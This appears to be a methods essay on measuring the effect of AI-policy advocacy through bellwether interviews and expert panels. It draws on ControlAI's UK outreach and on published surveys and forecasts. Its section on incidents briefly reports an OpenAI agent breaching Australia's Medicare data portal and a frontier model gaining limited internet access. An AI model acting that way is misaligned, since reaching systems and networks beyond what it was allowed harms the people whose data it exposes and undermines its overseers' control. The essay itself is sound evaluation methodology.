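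An amendment in the UK House of Commons would suit a bill debrief. On 18 March 2026 Sobel and other MPs from several parties tabled a clause that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), ControlAI helped draft the clause and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The evaluator could ask who first suggested using that bill, which wording the MPs changed, and how many of the co-sponsors ControlAI had briefed before they signed. Advocates may have learned some details from company employees who could lose their jobs, so those details belong in individual interviews.

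### What evaluations of AI advocacy have measured

There are few published evaluations of AI policy advocacy, and none of the prominent ones seems to have used bellwether interviews. The post on ControlAI is the most detailed. Its two authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on a draft. They declare a potential conflict of interest.

The paper reports that ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff briefing British politicians. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About 48.5 percent of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The paper compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and judges it among the fastest and most efficient.

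The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI if it covers only MPs. Of the 125, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, the climate campaign that the authors consider the closest match, signed up 192 MPs in about five and a half years, also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, got 87 in one year. ControlAI had a harder start, because almost no politician anywhere had endorsed its position, while the other two issues were already familiar. The result is still impressive for three people, but the claim of exceptional speed depends on counting peers and devolved politicians.

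Signatures are good evidence that briefings persuaded some people to sign. They do not show whether the signatories think about AI without being prompted, or whether other MPs have noticed. The paper reports that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. Bellwether interviews with people who never met ControlAI would help show which side's arguments had spread further.

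The evidence from Brussels is older and rests on advocates' own accounts. The European AI & Society Fund collected reports from its grantees in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act, and wrote its summary after it knew the result. *European AI Fund summary of mid-term reporting* (European AI & Society Fund, 2023) states that civil society organisations achieved "tangible impact in changing legislation." They may have, but the grantees were reporting to their funder. Publishing the April reports unedited would at least show how much credit the grantees claimed before anyone knew the result.

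### When an incident looks like a successful campaign

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

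Suppose an evaluator had interviewed policymakers in May and November, and advocates had briefed them about loss of control from July to October. If more respondents mentioned loss of control in November, the briefings and the incidents would explain the rise equally well.

Dates can sometimes separate the effect of an incident from the effect of briefings. An event can affect opinion only after people hear about it, so the evaluator needs the date of disclosure as well as the date of the event. The June breach could not have caused a rise among Australian officials in August, because the government did not yet know about it, but it could have caused one in October. The shape of the rise can also help, because news of an incident reaches most offices within days and may fade within weeks, while briefings reach them one at a time over months. The evaluator cannot distinguish a jump from a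 slow climb with two waves six months apart, but could with a short extra wave just after the disclosure.

The best evidence comes from people who heard about the incident but had no contact with the campaign. If unbriefed offices mention loss of control as often as briefed ones, there is little sign that the briefings added anything.

There are so many incidents that evaluators and sceptics of the campaign alike can nearly always find one shortly before a rise. It is better to decide in advance how serious or well known an incident must be, then list every one that qualifies, including those not followed by a rise.

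Incidents can also make advocacy easier. Staff who have just read about the Medicare breach may be more willing to take a meeting, and advocates may influence how they interpret the news. One legislator might blame the breach on an AI system out of control, while another might blame the company's poor security. A pause in training could convince some people that the danger is real and others that companies can regulate themselves. The evaluator can test whether advocates influenced these interpretations by comparing how briefed and unbriefed respondents describe the same incident, though few studies will have enough respondents who mention it.

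### A worked design: the power to block unsafe models

Suppose a coalition wants Congress to let the federal government block the release of unsafe AI models, as the Senate draft proposed. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the evaluator should track the proposed power in any bill that includes it. Starting the evaluation after the new members arrive prevents turnover from the November election from affecting the comparison.

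The coalition lists 400 congressional offices it would like to brief. Its staff cannot visit them all at once, so the evaluator picks 150 at random for briefings between March and September 2027, and the rest wait until after the second wave. ControlAI's American team, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people, briefed staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. At that rate, briefing 150 offices in seven months would take two or three full-time people. If the coalition refuses to postpone some offices, such as those of committee chairs, the evaluator excludes them from the random draw and the comparison.

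| Group | Wave 1, February 2027 | Wave 2, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices due for early briefings | 20 | 40 |
| Offices due for later briefings | 20 | 40 |
| Officials who do not work on AI | 10 | 10 |
| Reporters, lobbyists and researchers who work on other issues | 20 | 20 |
| Staff of AI companies and safety groups (reported separately) | 10 | 10 |
| Total interviews | 80 | 120 |

The evaluator holds another 40 interviews in reserve. If a qualifying incident becomes public between the waves, the evaluator conducts them within two weeks, in offices still waiting for a briefing. Each wave uses new respondents, so the 160 congressional interviews, including the reserve, require 40 percent of the 400 offices to agree. That rate is ambitious because staff are busy.

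The interview takes about half an hour:

1. Which three issues are taking up most of Congress's attention?
2. Which AI problems or opportunities do the people you work with talk about most? Name up to three.
3. What, if anything, should Congress do about the first one you named?
4. How familiar are you with proposals to let the federal government block the release of an unsafe AI model? Do you support them?
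5. How likely, in percent, is Congress to pass such a power by the end of 2028?
6. What are your answers to the last two questions for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress?
7. Has any event or conversation in the past six months changed how you think about AI? When did you hear about it, and from whom?

Question 7 comes last because respondents who have just recalled an incident would be more likely to mention loss of control in later answers. Stock trading is the comparison issue outside AI, unless Congress settles it before February, since that would itself reduce attention to it. Children's safety and data centres are the comparison issues within AI, as long as the coalition doesn't work on them.

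Suppose 6 of the 40 congressional respondents (15 percent) mention loss of control in the first wave, before any briefings. In the second wave, 12 of 40 in the waiting offices (30 percent) mention it, as do 18 of 40 in the early group (45 percent). The waiting offices had no briefing, so incidents, news and other campaigns are the more likely causes of their 15-point rise. The share rose by 30 points in the early group, and the additional 15 points are the best estimate of what the early briefings added. An evaluator who had interviewed only the early group would have reported the full 30-point rise without being able to separate the two.

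That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −6 to 36 points. Each group would need roughly 80 offices for the interval around a 15-point difference to exclude zero. Staff in briefed offices may also repeat what they heard to colleagues in waiting ones, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. The evaluator has to count offices that refused the briefing as part of the early group, because offices that accept one are probably more interested in AI to begin with.

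The whole design requires up to 240 interviews. Recruitment, the conversation and double coding might take about five hours per interview, though this is only a guess. At that rate, 240 interviews would take 1,200 hours, or around eight months' work for one person. A coalition that can manage only a third of them should keep the 80 congressional interviews in the second wave. The random order would still allow a fair test of the briefings, although these interviews alone would not show whether attention to loss of control had risen since February.

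## Expert panels on frontier AI policy

Few coalitions can afford 240 interviews, and even a full set may leave informed people disagreeing about why Congress wants to regulate AI companies. A panel of a dozen experts is much cheaper. In recent years, researchers have asked many experts structured questions about which AI risks matter most, what companies should do, how well they are doing it, and what will happen in the coming decades. Nobody seems to have asked a panel whether legislators' reasons for wanting regulation had changed.

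### Delphi studies and surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts on which AI risks deserve priority. An evaluator could compare the experts' priorities with the risks that legislators mention, but the study can't show whether legislators have changed their minds.

*Governing rapid technological change* describes its study as a Policy Delphi, the version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreement. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The paper reports the returning share as 63 percent, which is 12 of the 19 second-round respondents, but it was 55 percent of the 22 who started. The researchers also let newcomers join in round two and did not send out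 the first round's results in full, so nobody could revise an answer after seeing the group's. They explain that they wanted a wide range of views, which is reasonable, but the result is closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi panel.

The researchers defined consensus generously, as the combined share of any two neighbouring answers on a five-point scale, including the midpoint. They reported a "high" consensus of 82 percent on whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years, but this combined 41 percent who thought it unlikely with 41 percent who chose the midpoint. On another item, 80 percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 respondents worked in industry.

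The researchers also asked separately how desirable and how probable an outcome was, a good idea that evaluators can borrow. Eighty-six percent thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only about a quarter thought it likely. An evaluator who asks both questions can see whether the panellists reporting a shift are mainly the ones who wanted it.

The best-known early survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, is now mainly of historical interest. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85 percent agreed with each of 50 proposed practices, and 98 percent agreed with several, such as outside audits. Repeating the survey could reveal a loss of support, but agreement was already too high to rise much.

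Company staff agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues report these gaps as statistically significant, but their test treated every rating as a separate observation, so one employee who tended to agree could contribute 50 observations. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests.

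A more recent survey on foreign policy, Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More than 80 percent of respondents expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035. Respondents split over who would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46 percent expecting only a few actors and 54 percent expecting dozens. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle of the scale.

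Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about how AI will develop, or may have understood the question differently. A one-round survey can't show which explanation is right. In a Delphi panel, the organiser would read each side's reasons and reword the question if it had two meanings.

Survey findings can also change when they are summarized. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* states that more than 70 percent of respondents called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70 percent thought that an accident, if one happened, would make governance more coherent. An evaluator should therefore quote the original question.

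### Forecasts and grades

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest example of a survey repeated in waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics.

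LEAP sometimes repeats a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, made nine months apart on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Seventy-four percent of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 percent went up by more and 11 percent went down by more. An evaluator who follows the same panellists should report these shares as well as the average, because individuals can move in both directions even when the average rises only slightly.

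LEAP experts also forecast government action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A higher figure in a later wave would show that experts expected action sooner. Legislators' interest might not have grown, though, since a government agency can act without them.

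*AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a workshop where around 20 technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters worked in mixed teams. Only five or six people forecast each question, so each published median depended on the one or two answers in the middle.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine AI companies from A to F. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Each reviewer received the same evidence sheets, which covered events up to 3 June 2026. An evaluator could set up a panel the same way.

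The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or gave a mixture of As and Fs. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition, and either change could explain such a small gap.

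Missing information may also affect scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They received the four lowest scores. Answering the survey was one of the indicators, though these companies may also have had less to report.

| Exercise | Kind | Who took part | What it could tell an evaluator |
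|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi study | 272 experts | Which risks experts put first |
| *Governing rapid technological change* | Policy Delphi without full feedback | 29 experts, 12 of them in both rounds | Which policies experts wanted and expected in 2024 |
| Schuett and colleagues | Survey | 51 experts | Expert opinion on company practices in 2023 |
| Brandt and Segal | Survey | 362 respondents | What foreign policy experts expect by 2035 |
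| LEAP | Forecasting panel | Experts, superforecasters and the public. 264 from the first two groups answered both waves compared above | Whether experts expect government action sooner than they did |
| *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* | Forecasting workshop | About 20 people, five or six per question | How informed people expected governments to respond |
| Future of Life Institute | Grading panel | Seven reviewers | Whether companies' conduct changed, which might give legislators a reason to act |

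### Few outsiders, and many who know each other

It is hard to find people who understand frontier AI policy and have no stake in it. The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some have taken public positions on AI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known statement on AI risk. These backgrounds are acceptable for grading companies, but on a panel asked whether safety campaigners had changed legislators' minds, both reviewers would be judging a cause they had worked for. An AI company's lobbyist would have a similar stake on the opposing side.

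It is better to include people with a stake in the outcome and report their ratings separately, because those with the largest stakes often know the most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

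AI policy experts also read the same newsletters and meet at the same events. Schuett and colleagues held a workshop for the people invited to take their survey while the survey was still open, and 21 attended. Some attendees may have discussed the subject before answering.

If panellists are equally accurate and their errors are related, a simple formula shows how many independent opinions they are worth:

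Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of panellists and r is the correlation between any two panellists' errors. With nine panellists and a correlation of 0.25, the effective number is 9/3, or three. With a hundred people from the same circle it would be only 3.9, and it could never exceed four however many were added. With nine people drawn equally from three unconnected circles, and the same correlation inside each circle, it would be six. Nobody knows the true correlation on a real panel, but this arithmetic is a reason to recruit from a new circle before adding another person from an old one.

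Technical experts may also know little about legislatures. A machine learning professor who has testified once has heard only one committee's questions, and the offices that call her afterwards are probably the ones that were already worried. The foreign policy survey had a different imbalance. In that survey, 73 percent of respondents rated themselves familiar with international relations or global governance, but only 39 percent with technical developments in AI. Self-ratings help, but an evaluator should also ask how many conversations each panellist had with the committee's members or staff during the year in question.

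### Questions that events overtake

On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP's survey, which asked about restricted releases, had closed two days earlier. The directive did not settle that question because the models had already been released. An evaluator who asks a panel to watch for "government restrictions on AI" needs an equally exact definition, or panelists will disagree about whether such a directive counts.

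The foreign policy survey was still open on 12 June, so some respondents answered before the directive and some after it. In LEAP's spring survey, the organisers asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Three days before that survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which made the question much easier for people who answered on the last day.

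An evaluator should therefore record when each answer arrives and keep the rounds short. Dating the evidence file also helps, but it doesn't show what panellists may have learned from the news.

### Scoring the panellists

AI forecasts are a strong reason to test experts before trusting their consensus. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

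Todd, a LEAP panellist, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He identified two mistakes in his reasoning, and after he corrected them, his forecasts were more accurate.

Not every group underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. So informed people can differ a lot in accuracy, even on one benchmark, and an evaluator can't tell from job titles who is accurate.

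However, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities is not a good reason to trust someone's view of a Senate committee. Superforecasters became known for predicting geopolitical events, but according to Todd, they and the general public underestimated AI the most. Their skill did not carry over to AI, and AI forecasters may have the same trouble with politics. They can often extend a trend in benchmark scores, but a committee's priorities may depend on a new chair or an unpublished bargain.

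The scoring questions should therefore be about the legislature. Some can be short-term forecasts, such as whether a committee will vote on a particular bill within a month. Others can be about the past year, with answers that the evaluator has counted but not published. Ten or twelve questions are too few to rank individual panellists, but they may show that a group tends to overestimate how much Congress shares its concerns.

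### A worked panel: why senators want to regulate

Suppose an evaluator convenes a panel in February 2027 to judge whether the main reason for regulating frontier developers changed during 2026. The members elected in November 2026 take their seats in January, so the election can't explain a change within that year. The main item reads:

*Consider the members of the Senate Commerce Committee who favoured new legal duties for frontier AI developers. Out of every ten, how many would have given loss of human control as their main reason in January 2026? How many in December 2026?*

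Panellists do the same for the other reasons in the interview codebook, such as misuse, jobs and children's safety, plus "other", so that each month's numbers add up to ten. In a second item, they say how many members came to favour such duties during the year, because new supporters with a different reason could change the main reason even if no existing supporter changed theirs. In a third, they say which reason they think ought to matter most.

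The core panel has twelve people. Six follow Congress but do not specialise in AI: reporters, former committee staff and lobbyists who work on other issues. The other six follow AI policy from universities or think tanks and have taken no money from AI companies or campaigning groups in the past three years. No more than two of them should share a main funder. Two people from AI companies and two from safety groups also answer, but the evaluator reports each pair's answers separately and leaves them out of the medians.

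Before the first round, each of the 16 panellists discloses employers, clients, grants and investments from the past three years, any public position on AI regulation, and which of the others they have worked with. The evaluator publishes the names and interests of those who agree, but does not link them to ratings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for the foreign policy survey, promised not to attribute any response by name without explicit permission, and the same promise would suit this panel.

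The evidence file stops at 31 December 2026. Besides the usual records and campaign messages, it contains dated statements by the committee's members and a list of AI incidents with the date each became public. One AI company and one safety group can each add documents. Panellists give a first rating before opening the file and without consulting a chatbot. Chatbots are excluded because 55 percent of the foreign policy respondents used language models daily at work, and ratings from panellists who consulted the same model would not be independent.

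Here are some invented ratings for loss of control:

| Panellists | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six who follow AI policy | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (median 4) | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 (median 8) |
| Six who follow Congress | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 (median 2) | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 (median 2) |
| All twelve | Median 3 | Median 5 |

The AI specialists think loss of control became the main reason for most of these senators, while the people who follow Congress think nothing changed. Pooling their answers shows a moderate rise, from three senators in ten to five, which nobody on the panel believes happened. The pooled December median is also unstable. It jumps to 7 if a member of the congressional group who answered 2 drops out, and falls to 3 if an AI specialist who answered 8 drops out instead.

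The evaluator should report the two groups separately and use the second round to find out why they differ. The specialists may be describing senators who ask them for advice, or the congressional group may have missed private briefings. Each group should name the offices it has in mind, as far as it can without exposing a source.

A question with a known answer helps the evaluator decide how much weight to give each group. Before the panel starts, the evaluator codes the committee's 2026 hearings and counts how many of the senators who spoke about AI mentioned loss of control. Suppose the count is 5 out of 20, the congressional group's median estimate is 6, and the specialists' is 12. The specialists have probably overestimated the concern in general, so the evaluator should trust their main ratings less. This doesn't prove the congressional group right, because hearings are public and reporters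 watch them as part of their job. Senators may have said something different to the specialists in private.

Each of the two rounds lasts five working days, with three days in between for the evaluator to write the summary. The panel takes less than three weeks, but an AI company could still have an accident in that time.

At the start, the evaluator sends panellists a rule for handling news that breaks while the panel is running. An event in February 2027 can't change what senators thought in 2026, but it can change how panellists remember those views. After such an event, the evaluator reminds everyone of the cut-off date, marks the answers that arrived after the news, and treats the ratings given before the news as the main result. If the news reveals something about 2026 itself, such as a senator's private letter from October, the evaluator adds it to everyone's file, restarts the current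 round and keeps the earlier ratings for comparison.
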